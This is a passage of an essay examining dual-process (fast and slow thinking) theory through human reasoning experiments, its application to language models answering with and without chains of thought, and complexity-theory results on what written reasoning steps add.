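In *Fast logic*, Bago and De Neys (2017) tried to prevent this. They ran four experiments with 419 people in total, using arguments like the one about cigarettes and problems about base rates, meaning how common each group is. In one base-rate problem, a study contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and the participant has to say which group "Person L", who is funny, more likely belongs to. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the experimenters count accountant as the right answer because accountants are so much more common and the description is only mildly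 informative. In half the problems of each type, the tempting answer conflicted with the right one in this way, and in the other half the two matched.

The first experiment relied on instructions alone. In the second, participants had three seconds to give their first answer. Bago and De Neys set this limit after finding that 52 other people took between 2.6 and 2.9 seconds on average just to read the problems and click on any answer. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they gave their first answer, to keep their working memory busy. The fourth combined the deadline with the memory task. The table shows the average results on the problems with a conflict.

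| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The top row fits the default-interventionist theory, since on average people most often gave the tempting answer and didn't correct it. That outcome leads by a wide margin on the base-rate problems but by only about six percentage points on the logical arguments, and in the third and fourth experiments more answers to the arguments were right both times than wrong both times. The right final answers are a problem for the theory because most had been right from the start, 74.8% on the base-rate problems and 87.6% on the logical arguments. Correction happened, but it was rare. Adding a deadline and a memory task didn't reduce these shares, which in the fourth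 experiment were about 76% for base rates and 92% for arguments.

Because each problem had only two options, some right first answers must have been luck. Bago and De Neys reply that people did far better than chance on the problems without a conflict, and that each person tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next. So not everyone was guessing, but some people may still have guessed some of the time. On the problems without a conflict, about 8% of first answers to base-rate problems and 23% of those to logical arguments were wrong. If all of these were unlucky guesses, lucky guesses should be equally common. If people also guessed as often on the problems with a conflict, luck would account for about a quarter of the right first answers on base rates and half of those on arguments. The remaining right first answers would still be too many for a theory in which right answers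 come from correcting a first answer.

Neither task is demanding, however. To get the base-rate problem right, a person only has to notice that 995 is much more than 5. The bat-and-ball problem is a harder test, because the right answer takes some algebra and the usual version doesn't list it as an option. The seven studies of this problem in *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) also count against the corrective view. But they show that slow thinking adds justification. People who were right at first often struggled to say why, while those who were right after reflecting could usually explain their answer. This supports premise 2 in one respect, since proving a theorem means justifying it, not just guessing correctly that it is true.

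### De Neys's alternative

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, Wim De Neys (2023) uses these results in a wider criticism of dual-process theories. He calls their central mistake "exclusivity", the assumption that slow thinking produces certain answers that fast thinking cannot. Besides the two-response experiments, he cites a large 2020 study by Lawson and colleagues that used classic trick problems. Hurrying people or adding to their mental load lowered their accuracy from 62% to 52%, so they got most of their right answers without full use of slow thinking.

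People who get a trick problem wrong also seem to register the right answer. Suppose a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives a better chance of drawing a red marble, 10% instead of 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In many experiments with problems like this, people who fall for the trick take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version without it, such as one with 11 red marbles in the large tray. The same hesitation appears when they have little time or must do a memory task at the same time, although some researchers have failed to find it.

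De Neys admits that such experiments can never refute exclusivity outright. Dual-process theory has no defined time limit or level of mental load that shuts off slow thinking, so its defenders can always reply that participants still did a little of it. He therefore adds an argument about how people switch from fast to slow thinking, which doesn't depend on any experiment.

In the usual account, slow thinking monitors the fast answers and intervenes when one conflicts with its own conclusion. But it can't detect a conflict until it has reached a conclusion, so it must already be running. Some theorists suppose that a low-effort form of slow thinking does the monitoring, but if that is enough to reveal the conflict, the right answer didn't need much effort. Others add a third system to compare the two answers, but this system still needs the slow answer first. In Sloman's theory, both kinds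 of thinking always run together, so people don't need to switch between them, but this implies that people use scarce working memory on problems they could solve without it. Another possibility is that people switch to slow thinking only when someone tells them to or no answer comes to mind. De Neys thinks this view is at least consistent, but it can't explain why some people notice the trap in a problem by themselves.

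His solution is to let fast thinking produce several answers at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of two competing answers. Slow thinking starts when U rises above some threshold and stops when it falls below it again. Take a threshold of 0.6, chosen here only as an example. If the tempting answer has strength 0.9 and the right one 0.2, uncertainty is 0.3, and the person gives the tempting answer after at most a slight hesitation. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, uncertainty is 0.9 and the person stops to think. Thinking may weaken one of the answers, say from 0.6 to 0.1, which brings uncertainty down to 0.4 and ends the deliberation. If no answer comes to mind at all, both strengths are zero, uncertainty is 1, and slow thinking has to find an answer from scratch.

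The strengths come mostly from practice. An eight-year-old works out 3 × 10 by adding 10 + 10 + 10, while an adult knows that it is 30. In the same way, years of schooling with fractions may give people a quick sense that 1 in 10 is better than 9 in 100. This would explain why people with greater cognitive capacity seem to have better first answers, and not just a better record of correcting bad ones, which the older theory did not predict.

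De Neys presents the model as a sketch, and parts of it are weak. He says there is little direct evidence that right answers become automatic through practice. Quick judgments of whether an argument is valid may also rely on surface features that happen to accompany validity, and would then fail when those features change. The model's formula for uncertainty gives two equally weak answers the same uncertainty as two equally strong ones, so De Neys suggests multiplying it by both strengths, to give U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂. But this makes uncertainty zero when no answer comes to mind, so a completely new problem would never trigger slow thinking, though the model is meant to predict that it would.

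How much this weakens premise 2 depends on the problem. De Neys writes that fast thinking can compute whatever slow thinking can, but his examples limit this claim to problems for which people have had relevant practice. He accepts that someone facing an entirely new problem, with no answer coming to mind, can only deliberate. No experiment described here shows people doing unfamiliar multi-step work, such as 17 × 24, in three seconds while remembering a pattern of dots.

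### What the cognitive reflection test measures

Researchers have used Frederick's test to measure how willing people are to question their first answer. If many people who pass had the right answer from the start, the test may instead measure how good their first answers are.

Practice can change people's quick answers. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 problems of the same form and asked for a quick answer and a considered one each time. Some participants learned to avoid the tempting wrong answer, and they were as likely to do so through a sudden correct first answer as through careful thought. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes its author's own experience with three such questions. Someone who hates effortful thought, as the author does, would be expected to score zero, but the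 author gets two right because long familiarity with ratios and exponential growth makes the tempting answers unattractive. Only the bat and ball problem still takes the author a minute of concentration.

Frederick and Andrew Meyer have since found evidence that failing to check isn't the only reason people get the problem wrong. In eight experiments with 7,766 participants, some people saw a hint beside the bat-and-ball problem that 10 cents was not the answer. In the experiments that compared people with and without the hint, it raised the share of right answers by 17 to 23 percentage points, which shows that some people fail because they accept the first answer that comes to mind and could do better. But many people still got the problem wrong even though they knew the answer wasn't 10 cents, and in some of the experiments most of them did.

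A low score can therefore mean that a person didn't stop to think, or that they did but couldn't do the arithmetic. A high score can mean careful checking or well-trained intuition. Researchers still dispute the proportions, and Meyer and Frederick are not persuaded that most right answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. Either way, the test is a poor way to tell whether someone has slow thinking at all.

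The hint experiments also qualify premise 2. The participants had an opportunity and a reason to think slowly, but this was not enough, because slow thinking depends on what a person knows. A mathematician who spends a month on a proof carries results forward from one step to the next, which nobody can do by first impressions. But the mathematician also constantly relies on trained recognition, for example to see which approaches look promising and which lines of algebra look wrong. Proofs and scientific theories need slow thinking, but someone who can't produce them may lack more than that.

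Evans and Stanovich make the bolder claim that slow thinking gives humans the abstract hypothetical thought that underlies science, engineering and literature and that no other animal has. They support this mainly by comparing humans with other animals, but these animals also lack human language and have much smaller frontal lobes. The laboratory problems are too short to test this claim, since most take seconds or a few minutes and the achievements in premise 2 take months or years.

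### One underlying variable or two

Even the belief-bias experiments may be explainable without two kinds of thinking. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, point out that researchers measure a percentage, such as the share of arguments that people accept, and then assume, probably wrongly, that equal differences in the percentage reflect equal differences in the mind. If each argument seems to people to have a certain strength, and acceptance rises with strength along an S-shaped curve, one extra unit of strength might raise acceptance from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve but only from 88% to 95% near the top. A researcher who compared the gains of 23 and 7 points would conclude that two different processes were involved, even though strength had the same effect on acceptance through a single curve in both cases.

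State-trace analysis avoids this problem by using only the order of acceptance rates. It assumes that people accept a stronger argument at least as often as a weaker one, but makes no assumption about how much more often. If a single variable underlies people's answers both when they are hurried and when they are not, then an argument that ranks above a second argument in one condition cannot rank below it in the other. The invented figures below show the share of arguments that people accept.

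| Argument | In a hurry | No hurry, case A | No hurry, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid, unbelievable | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| Invalid, believable | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Valid, believable | 85% | 85% | 85% |

One variable, the apparent strength of an argument, could produce all the figures in case A, even though they look like good evidence for two kinds of thinking. Having time to think increases the average effect of validity on acceptance from 12.5 points to 30 and reduces that of believability from 42.5 points to 35, but the four types of argument stay in the same order. In case B, the valid but unbelievable arguments change places with the invalid but believable ones when people have time to think. No single variable can produce that change, because it would have to make the first type both weaker and stronger than the second.

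The actual results resemble case A. Stephens and colleagues took the experiments that Evans and Stanovich had cited as strong evidence, found nine papers with usable figures, and ran 16 tests. Evans's own experiment with time pressure gave points very close to a single rising curve. Judging whether a small departure from such a curve could be chance requires knowing how much individual participants varied. Most of the papers didn't report this, so the researchers tried three assumed standard deviations. At 10 percentage points, six of the 16 tests ruled out a single variable, but at 20 or 30 points none did. The 10-point assumption is optimistic, since the averages they had for similar experiments ranged from 15 to 25 points. The three tests that used reported figures for this variation didn't rule out a single variable either.

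The six possible exceptions came from three papers. Three of the six compared logic experts with beginners, one compared people with large and small working memories, and two tested people on Wason's cards with and without time pressure. The theory predicts that time pressure and working memory will make a difference, so these experiments would be worth repeating with larger groups.

Stephens and colleagues ran the same analysis on 63 sets of results about how people learn categories. The psychologist Gregory Ashby, whose theory of two learning systems this challenged, replied sharply. Ashby (2019) says that they misapplied the method, that their results are no evidence for or against multiple systems, and that their conclusion in favour of a single system was "preordained". Some of his criticism also applies to the work on reasoning. Failing to rule out a single variable does not show that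 there is only one, especially when the data are noisy and the groups are small. State-trace analysis also counts how many underlying quantities vary across two or more tasks (Ashby and Bamber, 2022), not how many mental processes are involved, so two processes that always rose and fell together in an experiment would produce a single curve.

Other work from the same group tests rival theories against each other, so it is harder to dismiss as a null result. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning*, compared judgments of whether a conclusion is plausible (induction) with judgments of whether it necessarily follows (deduction). In dual-process accounts, these judgments rely on different mechanisms. In a single-process account, people could rate every argument on one scale of strength and require more strength before they say that a conclusion "necessarily follows".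 The researchers modelled several versions of each account mathematically and tested them against people's judgments. Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, followed with three experiments on the same question and concluded that a single process can explain both kinds of inference.

### A difference of kind or of degree

The best-supported version of dual-process theory combines the definition from Evans and Stanovich with De Neys's account of where answers come from. Some answers come to mind without working memory, often more than one at a time, and with practice they are often right. People can also use working memory to hold intermediate results, compare answers and reason from suppositions. They do this when no answer comes or when the available answers are about equally strong. This version drops the claim that right answers to trick questions usually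 come from slow correction, and it doesn't need the two-column table.

Evans and Stanovich hold that fast and slow thinking differ in kind. Their best evidence comes from brain scans. If slow thinking were only more of the same activity, it should use the same brain regions more heavily. In belief-bias experiments, however, different regions are active when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. Resisting a believable but wrong conclusion involves parts of the right prefrontal cortex that psychologists link with self-control. Evans and Stanovich acknowledge that there are few of these studies. The state-trace results also show that a single variable fits most of the behavioural measurements just as well. De Neys takes no side and says his criticisms apply equally to theories with one kind of thinking and theories with two.

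Thinking can differ in both kind and degree, even within a single activity such as arithmetic. Someone working out 17 × 24 has to remember that 17 × 20 is 340 while multiplying 17 by 4, whereas someone recalling that 2 + 2 is 4 has no intermediate result to remember. It is reasonable to call this a difference in kind, because they get their answers in different ways. Among problems that have to be worked out, nearly everything else varies by degree, including how many results a person has to remember, how many steps depend on one another and how long the work takes. The same problem can also move from one kind to the other, as when a child needs several steps to work out 3 × 10 at the age of eight but simply recalls the answer a few years later.

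Premise 1 is therefore defensible if it means that people sometimes work through intermediate steps and sometimes don't. It is a much weaker basis for forecasting, because it doesn't imply that human abilities fall into two groups with a gap between them. Tasks lie on a single range, from those that take one step to those that take two hundred dependent steps, and a two-step task is only a little harder than a one-step task.

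## Whether the division carries over to language models

Premise 3 is that a language model answering immediately has only the fast kind of thinking. This is meaningful only if the features psychologists use to tell fast from slow thinking have counterparts in a model, and only some of them do.

### The features one by one

The difference in speed carries over most easily, since a model takes longer to answer when it writes out its working first. But each pass through the model is no slower when it writes working than when it gives an immediate answer. What counts as fast also depends on the comparison. Roitman calls all ordinary language models slow in comparison with specialised classifiers that return a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds. A language model typically takes half a second to five seconds.

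The closest counterpart to mental effort in a language model is the number of tokens it writes, but the match is only partial. Effort is a limited resource in people, whereas a forward pass takes no more time for a hard question than for an easy one, and answering one user doesn't make a model worse at answering another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning model R1, found that R1 resembles people in writing longer chains of thought about sentences that people find hard to process. However, it behaved very differently from people on simple sentences and could not regulate the length of its chains.

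Automaticity doesn't separate immediate answers from answers that follow a chain of thought. A forward pass runs whenever the program feeds text into the network, whether the model is producing an immediate answer or the 40th token of a chain of thought. Rule-following doesn't separate them either. A chain of thought may contain explicit algebra, but the model produces each symbol in the same way as it produces the next word of a story, and it can break a rule it has just written down. Evans and Stanovich had already dropped rule-following as a way to tell the two kinds of thinking apart in people.

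Working memory, which is used to define slow thinking, has a closer counterpart in language models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) point out that a model re-reads its own words each time it adds another, so the text can serve as an external short-term memory, like a notepad. A notepad is a better comparison than human working memory, because text doesn't fade and can hold thousands of intermediate results. They also say that models have no short-term memory inside the network, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

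The last feature is overriding a first answer, such as 10 cents for the ball. A model that starts by writing "let the ball cost *b*" has not given a first answer, so it has nothing to override. It does have something like De Neys's competing intuitions, since a forward pass gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the pass gives 0.5 to "10" and 0.4 to "5". In De Neys's formula, uncertainty would be 0.9, and a person would probably stop to think. But the program that runs an ordinary language model just picks one of the two tokens. Engineers can add a switch outside the model, and Roitman's guide covers systems in which a fast classifier passes low-confidence cases to a slower language model.

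### Trick questions

Early experiments made the likeness look strong. Researchers had given GPT-3 the three questions of Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test word for word, but three questions are too few for statistics, and GPT-3 had probably seen them in training. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore produced 150 new questions, 50 modeled on each of Frederick's. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. In another, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the task is to work out how long 4 people need for 4 jackets. The correct answer is 7 hours, but the tempting answer is 4. The third set of 50 involves things that double every day, like the lily pads in Frederick's test.

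The 2023 version of the paper covers OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The researchers also gave each of 500 people a random question of each type, and excluded 45 who said they had used a language model or other outside help.

| Who answered | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (largest, latest version) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
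| The same, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | about 95% | 0% | about 5% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Models smaller or older than the large GPT-3 models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitively appealing. For example, GPT-1 answered one question with "a lot". As models grew, they became good enough at parsing the questions to give the intuitive but wrong answers, and the large GPT-3 models gave them more often than people did.

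So far the results fit premise 3. GPT-3 wrote out no steps and usually gave the tempting answer. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out steps every time, and the share of tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. But most of its algebra was wrong, so other mistakes replaced many of the tempting answers.

GPT-4's results don't fit the division. It wrote out steps for about 85% of the questions without being asked. When the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer and no reasoning, it stopped writing steps and still got 88% right, more than twice the share people did. The same instruction made no significant difference to ChatGPT-3.5. In *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, Reese (2023) quotes Kosinski as saying these models have no "internal reasoning loops" and reports his view that their intuitions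 may be better than ours.

Practice may be part of the explanation. Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved examples of the same type before each question. Its score rose from 2% to 92% on the jackets type after two examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling type after seven. Both types can be solved by copying a number from the question or subtracting 1 from it. The bat-and-ball type has no such shortcut, since the answer is half the difference between the total and the other number. GPT-3 needed 30 examples to get from 0% to about 78% on that type. The training data for ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have included enough similar puzzles for them to learn the same tricks.

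This explanation works less well for a further 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. These questions need no mathematics and have little in common with one another. People noticed the error 26% of the time, GPT-3 18%, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and GPT-4 88%. The two newer models did so without a chain of thought. Bago and De Neys found that people who solve trick problems often have the right answer from the start. GPT-4 gave the right answer from the start much more reliably, so the reflection test can't show whether a model, or a person, has slow thinking.

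Current models still make more mistakes on some tasks when they answer immediately. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, which is one of Kahneman's examples of slow thinking. The models were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Most of the gain came on made-up words, whose letter counts a model can't have memorised.

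### Nudges with reasoning on and off

The letter counting was a preliminary check for an experiment on nudges, which are small changes to how a shop or website presents a choice. In the experiment, 3,600 AI agents each visited a simulated online grocery and chose one of two products in six categories. For some agents, the shop preselected one product, and for others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product got the nudge, so an agent that ignored the nudges would choose the nudged product half the time.

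According to dual-process theory, slow thinking should weaken the effect of a preselected option, which works through inertia. It should also strengthen the effect of a satisfaction label, which works only if the shopper reads it and takes it into account. Both predictions came true. Agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning, while the share who chose the labeled product rose from 96% to 98%.

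Effects in opposite directions are better evidence for the analogy than a general fall in errors, because any improvement in the model could reduce errors. But the effects are small. Preselection moved the agents' choices by 42 percentage points, from 50% to 92%, and high reasoning reversed only six of those points. The weaker response to preselection was concentrated in each company's larger model, and the stronger response to the label in the smaller ones, so the overall pattern comes partly from averaging over models that behaved differently. Following a satisfaction rating also isn't clearly a mistake, since the rating is information about the product. The researchers claim a similarity only in behaviour, not in the underlying process.

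### Reasoning inside an immediate answer

Suppose someone asks a model which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Unless the model has memorised that combination, it has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A person would hold the 86 in working memory during the second step, which makes this a small example of slow thinking. If a model used only fast thinking to answer immediately, it should fail such "two-hop" questions when it can't write anything down.

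The early evidence was mixed, because a right answer might have come from memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts in an immediate answer, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So they could take two reasoning steps without writing them out, but not reliably.

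Newer models are much better at multi-hop reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) built a set of questions from real facts that rarely appear together. Each type of question had so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
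|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four linked facts, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google provides no way to switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. Claude Opus 4 doesn't have this problem, and it still did three times as well as GPT-4 on two linked facts.

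The mistakes suggest that models struggle with steps that depend on one another. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right on questions that ask for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). The network can look up both numbers in parallel and then add them. On similar questions that also asked which element has that sum as its atomic number, Opus 4.5 got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89% to 36%. We would expect an extra dependent step to lower accuracy like this if a fixed number of layers limits how many steps fit into an answer.

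That limit has been further away than some people expected. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and offered the question about uranium and Euler as a test for 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

### How hard a problem a model can solve without writing

Greenblatt also measured immediate answers in mathematics. Models answered 80% to 90% of the problems from some well-known competitions at once, but did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, which suggests that they had memorised the answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, therefore assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, chiefly American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones. One of them asks in how many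 ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. (The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.)

When the models had to give the number immediately, GPT-3.5 got 10.9% of these problems right, GPT-4 16.6%, Claude Opus 4 37.0%, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 45.2%. Opus 4.5 did worse on the harder ones, so memorization can't explain most of its score. With room for 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 90.6%.

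Opus 4.5's score rose further, to 51%, when the prompt included meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Telling the model that it would get this extra text and then leaving it out had almost no effect, so the gain came from the tokens themselves, not the wording of the instruction. The network processes the extra tokens like any others, which gives it more places to compute and store partial results, but no more layers. *Reading Between the Dots* found structured computation of this kind in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no short-term memory apart from the words it writes.

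*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) adapted METR's measure to put the scores on a scale of human time. Opus 4.5 could immediately answer half the problems that take a strong high-school student 3.5 minutes, and this time horizon had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach nearly nine minutes by late 2026 and an hour by the end of 2028. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, not measurements of people. Greenblatt thinks they are roughly right, but a systematic error would change the 3.5-minute figure, and an error that differed between easy and hard problems would also change the doubling time.

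These results contradict premise 3 as first stated. A model can compute intermediate results within an immediate answer, and it can immediately solve some problems that take a good student several minutes of deliberate work, which is not fast thinking. An immediate answer is still limited to the steps that fit in a fixed number of layers, and models do far better when they can write out their work before answering, which doubles the score for Opus 4.5.

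The revised premise is less useful for forecasting a jump. In 2023, a forecaster might have listed the tasks that models failed without written steps and expected slow thinking to make all of them possible. By the end of 2025, models could do some of those tasks without written steps because of ordinary progress. A forecaster who credited slow thinking with the whole list and then added the usual trend would have counted those tasks twice.

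### One network, more passes

The results also support the more general objection that fast and slow thinking in a model are the same process in different amounts. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and each forward pass in a chain of thought would count as fast thinking if it stood alone. Something similar may be true of people. Someone working out 17 × 24 takes small steps, such as recalling that 7 × 4 is 28, and each is quick and automatic. The work is slow because there are many steps and the person has to keep track of them.

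There are cases between fast and slow thinking, as we would expect if the difference is one of amount. Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings, and users can also turn reasoning off in some other models. Greenblatt's extra text gives a finer scale, since the model does more computation without writing any reasoning, and nothing in the results looks like a second kind of thinking switching on. Given arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, Opus 4.5 got 46% right when the prompt stated the problem once, 55% with two statements, 58.5% with three and about 60% with five or more.

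A developer could still build a model with separate parts for fast and slow thinking. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. In its design, a base network writes the text and a second network reads the base's internal state. The second network sends back a few vectors (lists of numbers), which the base uses to predict what comes next. None of this "thinking" appears as words. For comparison, the paper also tested a single network with the same number of extra trainable vectors, which gave it as much room to think but no separate part to do it in.

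The two-part and single-network designs were each built from two small models, GPT-2 and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3. With GPT-2, the best two-part design averaged 48.5% on five standard benchmarks and the single network 48.1%, even though the two-part design had about twice as many parameters. The single network also came close to the two-part design on tests of reasoning, including school mathematics problems. On a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given ones, such as 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19), all the designs, including those with a separate "slow" part, got much worse as the puzzle used more numbers.

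With Qwen-3, however, the two-part design won clearly, by 49.4% to 40.7%. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that further training on ordinary text had damaged this model's benchmark scores, so the comparison may partly reflect how well each design recovers from that damage. They found that the vectors did little specialised work, and conclude that current two-part designs mostly add computation. Forcing the vectors to specialise improved the model's reasoning on puzzles but weakened its general command of language. The experiment used very small models and no written chains of thought, so it can't settle how large models reason, though it does weaken the idea that slow thinking needs a separate component.

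Defenders of the division can accept all this and reply that reorganising old parts can still produce a difference in kind. For example, in a circuit of logic gates with no feedback, the number of steps in a row is limited by the number of gates between input and output. If the output feeds back to the input through a memory, the same gates can run a program of any length. A chain of thought gives a language model the same kind of loop, so the number of steps can grow with the problem, unlike in a single pass.

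This reply is right about how models work, and it makes a version of premise 3 defensible. An immediate answer doesn't have the loop, and extra text in the prompt doesn't supply one. A loop makes long computations possible, but the model still has to get the steps right. With one sentence added to the prompt, GPT-3 wrote out its working for every trick question, yet 72% of its answers were still wrong. GPT-3 gained the loop immediately, but learning to use it well could take years, and a forecaster would see that learning as a steady rise in ability.

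## What sequential steps add in theory

The loop that a chain of thought creates is the best reason to expect a difference in kind, and this reason doesn't depend on psychology. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer, so beyond some length a single pass, with its fixed number of layers, should be unable to solve them. Theorists have tried to establish which problems these are and how many written steps a model needs to solve them.

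### Tracking five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of swaps.

| Swap the cups in positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 1 and 5 | E D C A B |
| 3 and 4 | E D A C B |

After these four swaps, cup E is in first place. Each row follows from the row above it and one swap. A model that writes out every row therefore performs the same small step for each swap, whether the list has four swaps or 4,000, because it can read the latest order in its own text.

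A model that has to name the first cup immediately has no rows to read. If it followed the swaps one at a time, using at least one layer for each, a model with 80 layers could follow at most 80 swaps. A quicker method is to merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement and, at the same time, merge 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Later layers merge the results in pairs until only one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list while the number of layers is fixed, so this method also fails on a long enough list, though nobody has proved that every other method does.

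### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the computation they need grows with input length, *n*. Five classes matter here, and each contains the ones before it.

- AC⁰: circuits with a fixed number of layers, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. They can't tell whether a long string of bits has an odd or an even number of ones.
- TC⁰: the same, with extra gates that report whether most of their inputs are ones. This lets them count.
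- NC¹: circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of *n*.
- L: problems that a computer can solve with an amount of working memory that grows with log *n*.
- P: problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Tracking the cups is in NC¹, because merging in pairs takes about log *n* rounds. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is also as hard as anything in NC¹, because a very shallow circuit can translate any NC¹ problem into a question about rearranging five objects. If TC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed number of layers, could track the cups, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

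Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. But Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still open whether TC⁰ differs even from P, which is thought to be much larger. Such questions may not stay open for long. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about algebraic circuits that theorists had long treated as a preliminary step toward P ≠ NP. Neither proof settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

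### What each number of steps makes possible

Two papers show what a transformer can compute if it writes a given number of tokens before it answers: *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| Tokens written | If *n* is 1,000 | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
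|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Only problems in L | Still only problems in AC⁰ |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and nothing that takes much more than *n*² time | At least everything that a circuit with about *n* gates can do |
| A power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems in P | Exactly the problems in P/poly |

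P/poly is like P but allows a different circuit for each input length. The columns differ partly because Li and colleagues fix the number of digits in the network's arithmetic, while Merrill and Sabharwal let that number grow with the logarithm of the text's length. When Li and colleagues also let it grow, they get TC⁰ in the first two rows, which is a tighter limit than L for log *n* tokens.

The cup problem belongs in the third row. Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track any number of swaps, and a model can do the same with a chain of thought about as long as the list of swaps. A model that answers immediately can't do this for long lists unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

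Merrill and Sabharwal proved their results by having each written token record one step of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. If CoT(*t*) stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with about *t* written tokens, and TIME(*t*) for those that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

A chain of *t* tokens can do at least as much as *t* steps of an ordinary computation, and at most about as much as *t*² + *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. In the proof by Li and colleagues, each token gives the output of one gate in a circuit, and later tokens can use that output.

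Ten tokens add almost nothing because a wide circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains of ten tokens. With 1,000 tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many to check. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help solve.

The limits in the table are better established than the abilities. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the limits for ordinary transformers but the abilities only for an idealised one. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. In the idealised transformer, it weights some tokens equally and ignores the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the attention used in practice can also simulate any Turing machine, if the chain can be as long as necessary.

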